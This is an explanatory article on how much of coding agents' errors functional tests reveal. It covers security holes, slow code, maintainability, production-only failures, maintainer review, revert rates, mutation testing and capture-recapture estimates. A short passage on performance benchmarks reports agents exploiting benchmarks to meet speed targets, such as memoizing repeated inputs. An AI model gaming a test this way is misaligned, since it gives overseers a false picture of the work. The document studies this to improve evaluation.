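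The benchmark scores progress after each round. If the old version passes 100 tests, the new version 150 and the current code 130, the score is 30/50, or 0.6. If the current code passes only 90, fewer than at the start, the score is −10/100, or −0.1. The final score, EvoScore, averages all rounds and can give later ones more weight, which lowers the score of an agent that makes quick progress and then stalls because its own code is messy.

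Most of the 20 models tested completed fewer than half of the tasks. Most of the progress came in the first four rounds of CI feedback, and weaker models tended to use all 20 rounds without finishing.

The results for regressions are worse. Most models got through fewer than 25% of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had passed before. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half of them.

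These figures sound alarming partly because a single regression in 20 rounds counts against a task. If each round independently had a 6.7% chance of a regression, only 25% of tasks would stay clean over 20 rounds (0.933²⁰ ≈ 0.25). Agents that finish early have fewer rounds, so their rate per round may be higher. The measure also counts regressions that the agent repairs in the next round. In a real project, these would never reach the main version if CI blocked the merge.

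Flaky tests may also have caused some of the apparent regressions. The paper's account of how the researchers built the tasks doesn't mention running the tests repeatedly to remove flaky ones. With a suite as flaky as the earlier example, hardly any agent would get through 20 rounds without an apparent regression. The two Opus models' results suggest that most of the benchmark's suites are much more stable than that, but a few flaky ones would still lower every model's figure.

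Chen and colleagues also report that regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. They suggest that agents turn to trial and error once the easy requirements are done. That explanation is plausible, but the count is little evidence for it, since 20 coin tosses give at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time.

The benchmark has since grown, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a release with 226 tasks. The published results can't show how much the CI feedback helps, because the agents always received it in the same form. A version in which the programmer sees the raw failures, or runs the tests before handing over the code, would show whether agents break so much because they can't keep track of a large codebase or because they learn about each mistake one round too late.

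## Errors that functional tests do not look for

A change can pass every test in the suite and still expose customers' addresses to strangers or make a page take two minutes to load. Functional tests don't measure how long the code takes to run, and they rarely include the inputs an attacker would choose.

Some of these errors go undetected only because nobody has written the right test. Others involve a property that is hard to check with a pass-or-fail test.

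| Kind of error | Why the tests pass | What a dedicated test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or unstated requirement | Nobody wrote the rule down, or the test repeats the misreading | Somebody who knows the rule |
| Security hole | The tests use honest users' inputs | An attack, and a way to tell whether it worked |
| Slow or wasteful code | Small inputs finish quickly anyway | A larger input and an agreed limit |
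| Poor maintainability | The output is right today | A future change to try out |
| Production-only failure | The test machine has different data, load, timing or settings | The same condition, recreated on purpose |

### Rules that nobody wrote down

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, describes an internal dashboard that a developer built with coding agents. The dashboard displays activity in a company's chat spaces, and its server must never send user names to the web page. An agent that hasn't seen this rule has no reason to leave the names out. If it includes them, the page still works and the functional tests still pass.

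The missing test would take minutes to write, but only by someone who already knows that responses must not contain users' names. It could add a user with an unusual name, request every page, and fail if the name appears in a response.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents 450 tasks based on 150 real security holes. Each hole was the basis for three tasks of different sizes, from filling in a function to rebuilding part of the project. The task descriptions cover what the program should do but never mention security, while hidden tests check both. In eight of the 150 cases, the program revealed information it should have kept private. The agents made 144 attempts at these eight cases, and only one attempt passed both the functional and the security tests.

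Not all of these are clearly agents' errors, since a programmer given the same description might also have returned the data. The researchers repeated the tasks on four of the models with a one-sentence request for secure code added. This helped a lot with some weaknesses but hardly at all with this one, probably because a request for security doesn't specify which data is private.

An agent can also misread a rule that the task does state, as in the earlier example of the discount and the delivery threshold.

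### Security holes

In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports archives of files in YAML, a text format for structured data. It read the files with `new Yaml().load(text)`, a call to the SnakeYAML library. It also wrote its own test, which grew to 33 checks after the model found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests.

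A YAML file can contain tags that name Java classes, and the library's default reader creates objects of those classes. An attacker who uploads a file can therefore choose which objects the server creates, and may be able to use this to run their own code. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safer reader from the same library and passed both sets of tests. The two readers give the same result on an honest user's file, so a functional test doesn't reveal which one the code uses.

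Several benchmarks grade the same code for both function and security. An early one, *BaxBench* (2025), tested 11 models on 392 tasks in building web backends, and even the leading models rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests for real Python projects. Human programmers had first written each feature with a security hole and later fixed the hole. The security tests are based on the tests they added with the fix.

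| Benchmark and agent | Passes functional tests | Passes functional and security tests | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2 |
| SusVibes, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 93.0% | 28.5% | 64.5 |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 73.6% | 18.0% | 55.6 |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 89.1% | 24.7% | 64.4 |

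The GPT-5.4 figures come from *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026). The same model averaged only 68.8% and 20.3% across three agent programs, so the software around the model matters a lot. Claude Fable 5 had the best joint result on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, at 25.1%.

The functional score rose by 36 points between the two SusVibes agents in the table, and the joint score rose by 17. The share of working changes that were insecure fell from 79% to 69%. Security seems to be improving more slowly than function, though two agents are weak evidence for a trend.

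These results show that when a task makes a security hole easy to introduce, passing the functional tests is very weak evidence that the agent avoided it. They do not show that three-quarters of agents' ordinary code is insecure, because both benchmarks consist entirely of tasks where earlier code had a known hole, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured large repairs in large projects when choosing public vulnerabilities for their benchmark.

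Agents can also copy vulnerabilities from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to complete the same function in two versions of a C or C++ project, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was insecure. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average in the insecure version. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, so they often had the knowledge to spot the mistake but hadn't used it while writing the code.

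Reminders help some models. The sentence about security raised GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score from 24.7% to 46.2% and lowered its functional score by only 1.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained just 1.1 points. In the older SusVibes experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet already had a general reminder, and telling it the exact type of weakness to avoid raised its joint score only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

### What a security test needs

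A security test needs an input that exposes the vulnerability and a reliable way to judge what happened, and either can be hard to get. In one SusVibes task, the agent had to write Django's password-checking function. Its version returned immediately if an account had no usable password. The answer was correct, but it came back faster than the answer for a nonexistent username, so an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames were real.

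Once somebody knows about this timing attack, the test is simple to write. It can replace the slow password calculation with a mock and check that the function still calls the mock when the account has no usable password, so it doesn't need to measure small differences in time.

Le and colleagues compared four kinds of security feedback by having GPT-5.4 mini repair its own code over five rounds. The tasks came from CWEval, a benchmark with both functional and security tests, and the researchers kept these tests hidden. The table shows changes in percentage points.

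| Source of feedback | Code that the feedback rated secure | Code that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes attacks, and a separate checker judges the recorded runs | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL, which searches code for known patterns | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Model reads the code and judges it | +16.0 | 0 |
| Model writes attacks and the expected outputs | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The two methods that start with a model's attacks differ mainly in the oracle, the part that judges the result. One has the model write a complete test, so the model has to know the right response to a strange input. The other uses a separate checker that looks at what happened, such as a crash or a leaked file. In another comparison, GPT-5.2 judged 88% of cases correctly from a record of the run, compared with 61% from the source code.

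The gains were smaller in full repositories. On SusVibes, this feedback raised GPT-5.4's joint score from 20.3% to 25.3%, averaged over the three agent programs. Finding the right attack in a large project is probably harder than in a short exercise.

Security tests can also be faulty. Wu and colleagues found that many of the tests they inherited inspected the source text instead of running an attack, so a program could sometimes pass just by containing a particular comment. They rewrote the tests and checked that vulnerable code still failed when they pasted in the fix as comments. *SecProbe* (2026) applies mutation testing to the same problem. Its instructions for building tasks call for adding deliberate flaws to a secure program, and each flaw must lower the program's score on the hidden tests.

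Teams can write tests for the attacks they know about, but many of these tests are missing. Showing that a program has no security holes is much harder, because passing the tests shows only that the attacks somebody tried did not work.

### Slow or wasteful code

Suppose an agent writes this function for the shop's monthly report:

```python
def order_totals(db, customers):
    return [db.total_for(c) for c in customers]   # one query per customer
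```

If a function queries the database once per customer to fetch each total, a test with three customers sends three queries and finishes almost instantly. With 50,000 customers and 2 milliseconds per query, the function takes 100 seconds, although a single query could have fetched all the totals.

Agents make mistakes of this kind. Security experts audited 20 of Qwen3.8-Max's failed attempts at Wu and colleagues' tasks and found problems that included display code whose running time grew with the square of the input size, so ten times as much input would take about a hundred times as long.

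Ordinary tests are poor at detecting changes in speed. *SWE-Perf* (2025), a benchmark of 140 optimisation tasks, measures speed mostly by timing the projects' existing unit tests. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the benchmark's human-written optimisations three times on each of four types of cloud machine. In the median SWE-Perf task, the optimisation changed the running time by only 0.03%, while the results varied by 1.41 percentage points between runs. Only 11 of the 140 optimisations met the benchmark's own standard in every run. If these unit tests can't reliably detect an expert's improvement, they probably won't detect an agent's slowdown in the same code.

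Tests designed to put more strain on the code do better. In another benchmark, SWE-fficiency, 411 of 498 optimisations met its standard in every run. In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues generated performance tests for 102 tasks in 10 codebases. Only 39 of their reference optimisations met the standard every time, but 91 were always faster than the original code.

In GSO, an agent receives a codebase and a script to speed up. According to Epoch AI's *GSO* page, the agent succeeds if it achieves at least 95% of the human programmer's speed-up. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues report that by April 30, 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41.2%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 27.5%.

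These scores measure what agents can do when asked for speed. There is less evidence about how much agents slow code down when they work from an ordinary bug report, which doesn't ask for speed. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) measured patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Lite. On 71 tasks that both models solved, Claude Opus 4.6's patches used a median of 0.05 seconds more processor time and 4.5 megabytes more memory than Claude Sonnet 4's. Differences that small hardly matter, but the benchmark's tests would also have missed the problem in `order_totals`.

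A performance test also needs a speed threshold for passing, and the choice of threshold can decide whether a submission passes. Chen and colleagues looked at ten public submissions for each of 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks. At least one submission was faster than the original code in 449 tasks, but at least one matched the human optimisation in only 384.

Agents can also meet a speed target without making the program faster in normal use. *GSO Leaderboard* now adjusts scores for tricks such as memoization, which stores answers to avoid recalculating them. Memoization can be a good optimisation, but it is useless if only the benchmark repeats inputs. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui also found that some large speed-ups came from exploiting the benchmark. A performance test should therefore vary its inputs and check the answers as well as the time.

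A test of the monthly report can count database queries instead of measuring time. It could run the function with 3 customers and again with 30, and fail if the number of queries grows. If a test must measure time, comparing two input sizes on one machine is safer than setting a limit in seconds. When doubling the input quadruples the running time, the difference is far larger than the usual variation between runs.

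### Code that is hard to change

The developer of the chat dashboard gave the agents hardly any guidance on code quality. When the developer later changed how users choose a date range, the agent had to edit more than 40 files. Agents had also written three nearly identical files for three parts of the server, and had written new code for a request on one page although two other pages already shared code for it.

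The dashboard still worked, so a functional test would have passed. But if the team later wants to handle errors differently, somebody has to find every copy of the code, and any copy they miss becomes a latent error.

Automatic rules can catch some of these errors. The developer limited the length of files and functions, and banned certain imports between parts of the program. The agents broke the import rules a few times and fixed the code after seeing the error message. But the length limits led them to split the web interface into smaller and smaller components that passed long lists of values to one another. An analysis of which files depended on which was even less useful, because it flagged two deliberate design choices as problems. A language model that read the code itself gave better advice, although it found another problem on a second run.

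This is one person's experience with one application, so it can't show how common these problems are. Sun and colleagues' comparison of patches gives some numbers, with the developers' reference patches as a baseline. It used CodeQL and CodeScene, a tool that scores how easy code is to maintain.

| Patches that made the code worse | Four models | Reference patches |
|---|---|---|
| According to CodeScene | 15.8–26.3% | 19.6% |
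| According to CodeQL | 5.3–14.8% | 50.5% |

The models did about as well as people on CodeScene's measure and much better on CodeQL's. The tools measure different things, and neither score alone would be a good pass mark. The patches are also small (a median of three changed lines for Claude Opus 4.6 on the tasks it shared with Claude Sonnet 4), which leaves little room for the duplication that built up in the dashboard. Newer models weren't consistently better than older ones on the same tasks, but most pairs of patches got identical scores, so the study could easily have missed a small difference.

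A more direct test would be to request another change and measure how much work it takes. SWE-CI does something similar by making agents build on their own code for up to 20 rounds. But an ordinary team doesn't know which changes it will need next year, and can't wait that long to decide on a pull request. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks score controlled runs and don't track accepted code in active projects.

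Tests can enforce particular rules, such as a ban on an import, but it is hard to write a test for maintainability as a whole.

### Failures that appear only in production

The agents' code for the dashboard also fell back on mock data when a user wasn't logged in. The pages would look fine on a test machine where nobody logs in, but in production, a user whose login had expired might mistake the invented figures for real ones. A test could easily catch this by requesting a page without a login and checking that it returns an error.

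Many failures that seem to need a production system have a small cause that a test can recreate. Here are four examples from the shop:

| Condition | Failure | Test that recreates it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Old orders store the total as the text "50", which Python can't compare with a number | Pass the text "50" to `delivery_fee` |
| Configuration | The production settings file has no free-delivery threshold | Load that file in CI and check for the threshold |
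| Load | Each order opens a database connection and never closes it, and the limit is 100 | Process one order and check that its connection closes |
| Timing | Two customers buy the last item at the same moment | Pause one purchase after the stock check, then start the other |

Only the data example can be tested with an ordinary unit test of one function and no extra setup. The configuration test needs a copy of the real settings without the passwords, and the timing test needs a way to pause the program at exactly the right place. Running the normal tests more often wouldn't reveal the timing error, because they process one order at a time and the two purchases never overlap.

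The hard part is thinking of the condition before it causes a failure. An agent that has never seen the old orders has no particular reason to test a text value. After the first crash, the value is in the error log, and anyone can write a test for it within minutes.

Other failures depend on things that a small test has to leave out or imitate. A mock of a payment service can reproduce a timeout, but it can't reveal that the real service sometimes accepts a payment and then times out. Hardware can matter too. When Chen and colleagues moved the GSO optimisations between machines, one optimisation failed because it relied on a processor instruction that didn't work on all of them. To find a problem like that before release, a team has to run the program on the kinds of machine its customers use.

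## How much of an agent's error profile tests surface

An agent's error profile is the full mix of errors it makes. The surfaced share is the part of it that tests bring to light:

surfaced share = errors that tests expose ÷ all errors the agent makes

Suppose an agent makes ten errors while adding discount codes to an online shop. Its own tests expose six, which it fixes before opening a pull request, and CI exposes a seventh. A reviewer spots the eighth, a customer complains about the ninth a month later, and nobody ever notices the tenth. The surfaced share is 70%, because tests exposed seven of the ten errors. The team can't calculate this share because it doesn't know the tenth error exists.

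The team will probably overlook the first six errors too. The pull request contains only the last four, and CI caught one of them, so counting from the pull request gives a detection rate of 25%. Benchmarks also grade only the finished patch. An agent's log records failing runs, but not every failing run indicates an error, so someone would have to read the whole log to count the repaired errors. The finding that most failed patches had passed one of the agent's own checks also excludes repaired errors.

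Most published studies start from the finished patch. If each wrong patch counts as one error, the share of errors that tests surface is 1 minus the miss rate.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

A project's maintainers can check agents' patches for errors that tests missed. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx, and one maintains the test framework pytest. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

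The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or request changes, and were not told whether a person or a model had written it. METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 reference patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% scores 50%. Before this adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. After it, the gap was 24.2 points.

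Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. With the adjusted figure, the tests rejected about 42 of every 100 patches and passed another 24 that weren't fit to merge, so by this count they caught 42 of 66 bad patches, or 64%. With the unadjusted figure, they caught 42 of 77, or 55%.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches as often as good human ones. METR's standard error of 2.7 points also leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 patches, a 95% interval for that rate runs from about 55% to 81%. That uncertainty alone could put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

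A rejected patch may still work, though, if its only fault is code quality. The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus passed review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its patches failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

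The maintainers' objections went beyond small details. They also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the reference patches scored 80% or more. When METR used 80% as the pass mark instead, the models' scores were again about half their test scores.

In real projects, the rejection of a pull request is even weaker evidence of an error. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent. Alam and colleagues likewise link many unmerged fixes to workflow and timing.

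METR lists several limits of its study, which covers part of one benchmark and one agent program. The issues are old, the maintainers had no CI results, and they may have recognised some of the reference patches. Each agent had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review. The newest model dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better or worse. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but METR calls this weak evidence, and the trend isn't significant when the analysis includes only the leading model of each period.

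### A ceiling from two sets of tests

Stricter tests offer another way to find errors that the first tests missed. In the SWE-ABS experiment, the original tests rejected 106 of the top agent's 500 patches and the strengthened tests 83 more, so the original tests surfaced about 56% of the 189 errors that either set found. The same sum for the five highest-ranked agents, from the scores that Yu and colleagues report, looks like this:

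| Agent | Patches the original tests rejected | Further patches the strengthened tests rejected | Surfaced by the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 106 | 83 | 56% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 113 | 60 | 65% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 116 | 78 | 60% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 116 | 65 | 64% |
| ACoder | 118 | 73 | 62% |

The top agent has the lowest share, as one would expect if agents climb the ranking partly on errors that the original tests miss.

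The 56% figure is calculated as if the two sets of tests together found every wrong patch. Any wrong patches that both missed would lower the figure. If they missed another 40, for example, the original tests surfaced only 106 of 229, or 46%.

It also assumes that every rejection was right. When Yu and colleagues left out the tasks whose new tests they had corrected by hand, total rejections across all 30 agents fell by 23%. The same reduction would cut the 83 to 64 and raise the surfaced share to 62%. False alarms in the original tests would lower the share. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 Verified tasks. If those flaws caused 30 of the 106 original rejections, the tests surfaced 76 of 159 real errors, or 48%. Each assumption therefore shifts the share by six to ten points.

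A bigger problem with applying the 56% to other projects is that the benchmark's tests include the ones developers wrote for the fix, which an ordinary project doesn't have yet. Suppose 80 of the 106 rejected patches failed only those tests. The earlier tests would then have surfaced 26 of the 189 errors, or 14%. The published scores don't separate the two groups of tests, so the real split is unknown.

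However, neither figure includes the errors that the agent caught and repaired before finishing. If tests had exposed 100 of those, they would have surfaced 206 of 289 errors over the whole run, or 71%, even though the finished patches would be the same.

### Repairs after the merge

Some errors escape both tests and review and show up only in later bug fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset for 30 days each. In 22.9% of cases, a later bug fix changed at least one of the same files, but most of those fixes repaired something else. The researchers used a language model to compare each pull request with the later fix, after checking its judgements against human labels. It classified 4.5% of the agent pull requests as having introduced a problem that needed a fix. In repositories where agents and people both contributed over the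 same period, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The 4.5% is a lower bound on the share of merged changes that were wrong. It leaves out errors nobody noticed, as well as fixes that touch only other files, arrive after 30 days, or form part of a larger change. On Verified, 15% to 20% of the leading agents' passing patches differed from the reference patch in ways that matter. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks are different and nobody had reviewed the Verified patches. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many errors in merged code last longer than a month.

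*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects for about a year. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as people's. But bug fixes changed 4.0% of agents' lines within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of people's. The overall rate of corrective work (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) was 49% higher for agents' lines, with an interval from 5% to 112%. The rate of reverts alone was 42% higher, but the interval runs from 43% lower to 254% higher, which is too wide to show whether agents' lines are reverted more or less often than people's.

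Agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance for every additional ten percentage points of a project's changes that were merged without review. In Xia and Miller's table, projects with a larger share of test files among their changes also had more maintenance of agents' code, though the estimate is far from precise. This suggests the opposite of their written claim that weaker testing is associated with more maintenance. The study therefore provides no evidence that better-tested projects have fewer late repairs.

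The comparison of bug fixes also depends on how researchers identify them. Xia and Miller mostly used rules based on file types and the wording of commit messages, with a language model for unclear cases. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared keyword rules with three language models on 5,303 commits that modified merged code. The keyword rules counted one commit, titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", as a bug fix, although it only restyled the code. The language models' labels matched human labels far better than the rules' labels did. After correcting for the models' mistakes, Rahman and colleagues found that about one in four modifications fixed a defect, in both agents' and people's code. When they repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result for bug fixes depended on which classifier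 they used.

This doesn't refute the 49%. Xia and Miller's rules matched one author's labels almost perfectly on a sample of 100 commits, so they were much better than the simple rules Rahman and colleagues tried. The 1.62 from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues is somewhat firmer evidence, because their language model compared each fix with the change it was supposed to repair. Agents' merged code probably needs more fixes than people's, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

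### Flat revert rates

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. Companies track reverts because they are easy to count, and a steady revert rate looks like evidence that quality has not declined.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Yet reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before.

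A falling revert rate can partly reflect growth in the number of pull requests. He et al. estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. A team that used to have 20 reverts in 1,000 pull requests would now have 28 in 1,800. Its revert rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, although it would have to undo 40% more changes.

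Bug-fix pull requests rose 2.6-fold, from about 14% of the total to about 20%. He et al. can't tell whether these fixes repaired new AI-written code or old defects. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. They seem to have been busier in general, with no significant excess of fixes after 7 or 14 days. This check can't link a fix to the code it repairs, and it misses fixes by other developers.

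A revert requires several things to happen:

revert rate = share of changes that are wrong × share of those that somebody notices × share of noticed errors that somebody undoes with a revert

Suppose 10% of changes are wrong, people notice 40% of the errors, and they revert half of the ones they notice. The revert rate is then 2%. If the share of wrong changes doubles to 20% and less careful review halves the share of errors people notice, the revert rate is still 2%, but unnoticed errors rise from 60 to 160 per 1,000 changes.

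A flat revert rate is decent evidence against a sudden increase in obvious breakage, since people notice a crashed checkout within minutes and revert the change that caused it. He et al. reach a similar conclusion, but warn that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. A discount bug that slightly overcharges some customers may go unnoticed for months. By then a developer will probably write a fix, because reverting the change would break other code that depends on it.

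### Planting faults

Mutation testing can avoid some of these problems because the team knows how many faults it planted. If the tests catch 30 of 50 planted faults, the estimated share of faults they surface is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%.

The same result gives an estimate of how many errors the agent made in total. Suppose the tests also exposed 24 real errors in the agent's work that month. If they catch 60% of real errors too, the agent made about 24/0.6 = 40 errors, and about 16 of them got past the tests.

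This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to catch as the agent's real ones. A swapped operator is probably easier to catch than a misread discount rule. The plausible but wrong patches that Yu and colleagues had a model write are closer to agents' real errors. A team can also reuse its agent's past errors, but a sample taken from customer complaints makes the suite look worse than it is, because the tests missed all of those errors at the time. If developers added a test with each fix, the team has to leave those tests out, or the suite will catch every error in the sample.

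### Capture-recapture

A team can estimate the number of defects in code the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists mark the fish they catch, release them, and check how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. For defects, tests serve as the first catch and code review as the second.

Suppose the tests find 40 defects in a batch of agent changes, a reviewer finds 30, and 20 defects are on both lists. The tests found 20 of the reviewer's 30, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all the defects, the total is 40 ÷ (2/3) = 60. In general:

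estimated total = (found by tests × found by review) ÷ found by both = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

| | Review finds it | Review misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests find it** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Tests miss it** | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
| **Total** | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The two methods found 50 different defects between them, so about ten of the estimated 60 remain undiscovered. The tests found 40 of the 60, or 67%. Chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain by about 11 in either direction, although it can't be below the 50 already found.

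The reviewer has to see the code before the agent repairs the defects that the tests found, and without seeing the test results. If the agent repairs those defects first, the reviewer can't find them, so the overlap between the two sets of findings is close to zero and the estimated total number of defects is far too large. The team can save the agent's first complete version of each change and give it to the tests and the reviewer separately. Somebody also has to confirm that each reported defect is real and decide which reports describe the same one.

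The formula assumes that a defect the tests find is no more likely than any other to catch the reviewer's eye. That is seldom true, because some defects are easy for both. Suppose the batch really contains 110 defects, 30 easy and 80 hard:

| | Number | Tests find | Review finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy defects | 30 | 24 (80%) | 24 (80%) | 19.2 |
| Hard defects | 80 | 16 (20%) | 6 (7.5%) | 1.2 |
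| Total | 110 | 40 | 30 | 20.4 |

The team sees the same 40, 30 and roughly 20 as before, and again estimates a total of about 60. But there are actually 110 defects, so the tests surfaced 36% of them, not the 67% the estimate implies. The large overlap comes from the easy defects, so it is little help in estimating how many hard ones are left. Errors that neither method can find, such as a timing error that no test triggers and no reviewer would spot by reading, don't affect the estimate.

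Estimating the two groups separately would remove this bias, giving the correct totals of (24 × 24) ÷ 19.2 = 30 easy defects and (16 × 6) ÷ 1.2 = 80 hard ones. But a real team has to sort the defects into groups without knowing how likely each one was to be found, and its overlaps are whole numbers. The estimate for the hard group is 96 if the tests and the reviewer have one hard defect in common, and 48 if they have two.

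## Making tests catch more

A team can write more tests by hand to catch more errors, but people and agents tend to test the cases they already had in mind while writing the code. Four other methods get the inputs, the expected results or both from other sources: planted faults, general rules checked on generated inputs, an existing program that does the same job, and large suites written for a published standard.

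### Planted faults

When mutation testing shows that a suite misses a planted fault, a language model can write a test that catches it. Meta's ACH system does this for one type of fault at a time. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on privacy faults. The input is a past privacy bug, a class and the class's existing tests.

1. A language model writes a version of the class that contains similar faults.
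2. The system keeps that version only if it builds and the existing tests still pass.
3. The model judges whether the faulty version can ever behave differently from the original, and the system drops it if not.
4. The model writes a test that has to pass on the original and fail on the faulty version.
5. An engineer reviews the test like any other proposed change.

The system started with 10,795 classes. Step 2 left 9,095 faulty versions, step 3 left 4,660, and these produced 571 tests. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed at two events in December 2024, though they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. Nearly half of the 571 tests (277) added no line coverage, so a tool that looked only for uncovered lines would have discarded them.

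ACH's main weakness is that every test has to pass on the current code. If the shop's delivery function already charges for orders of exactly 50, ACH can only write tests that accept the charge. It protects working code from future mistakes but can't find a mistake that an agent has just made. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examines how tests that enforce a fault persist and accumulate over a project's pull requests.

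*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that tests the change itself. It generates catching tests, which pass on the old code and fail on the proposed change. Suppose an agent tidies the checkout code and accidentally turns `>=` back into `>`. The system reads the change, its title and its summary, and lists ways the change could go wrong, such as moving the free-delivery threshold. It plants each fault in the old code and writes a test for it, then runs the tests on the agent's version. A test that requires free delivery at 50 fails there, and the system messages an engineer to check whether the new behaviour is intended.

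This method produced at least one such failure for 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% to 3.6% for tests generated from the old code alone. The failures often don't indicate a bug, because the test treats the old behaviour as correct even if the task was to change it. Filters using rules and language models cut the number of cases that people had to review by about 70%. The researchers then contacted engineers about 41 failures. Eight were real bugs (19.5%, 95% interval about 10% to 34%), and four of those would have caused serious failures in production.

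That seems worthwhile, since engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. At five minutes each, the 33 unconfirmed reports would have taken them less than three hours. But nobody knows how many bugs the system missed. It also checks only changes rated as risky, and it runs overnight on spare machines, so most agents would have finished their task before the result arrived.

### Faults in the changed lines only

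Mutation testing is slow because each planted fault needs its own test run. With a suite that takes 41 seconds, 500 faults take almost six hours. If an agent changes ten lines and they have room for 20 faults, testing only those faults takes about 14 minutes. Limiting the faults this way may also make them more realistic. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* cites earlier work in which faults relevant to a change correlated more strongly with real bugs than faults drawn evenly from the whole program.

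*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) applies the idea to agents' solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified. The agents' own tests caught 68.1% of 1,962 faults planted in code that the agents had changed. Only 5.2% of the faults were caught by the agents' tests but missed by both the benchmark's tests and the project's original suite. That figure probably understates what the agents' tests would add in an ordinary project, which doesn't yet have the developers' tests for the fix.

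The planted faults that tests miss also show where a suite is weak. In the chat dashboard described in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, one file had 100% statement coverage, yet 13 planted faults in it went undetected. The file had no unit tests of its own, and one broad acceptance test ran its functions without checking what they returned.

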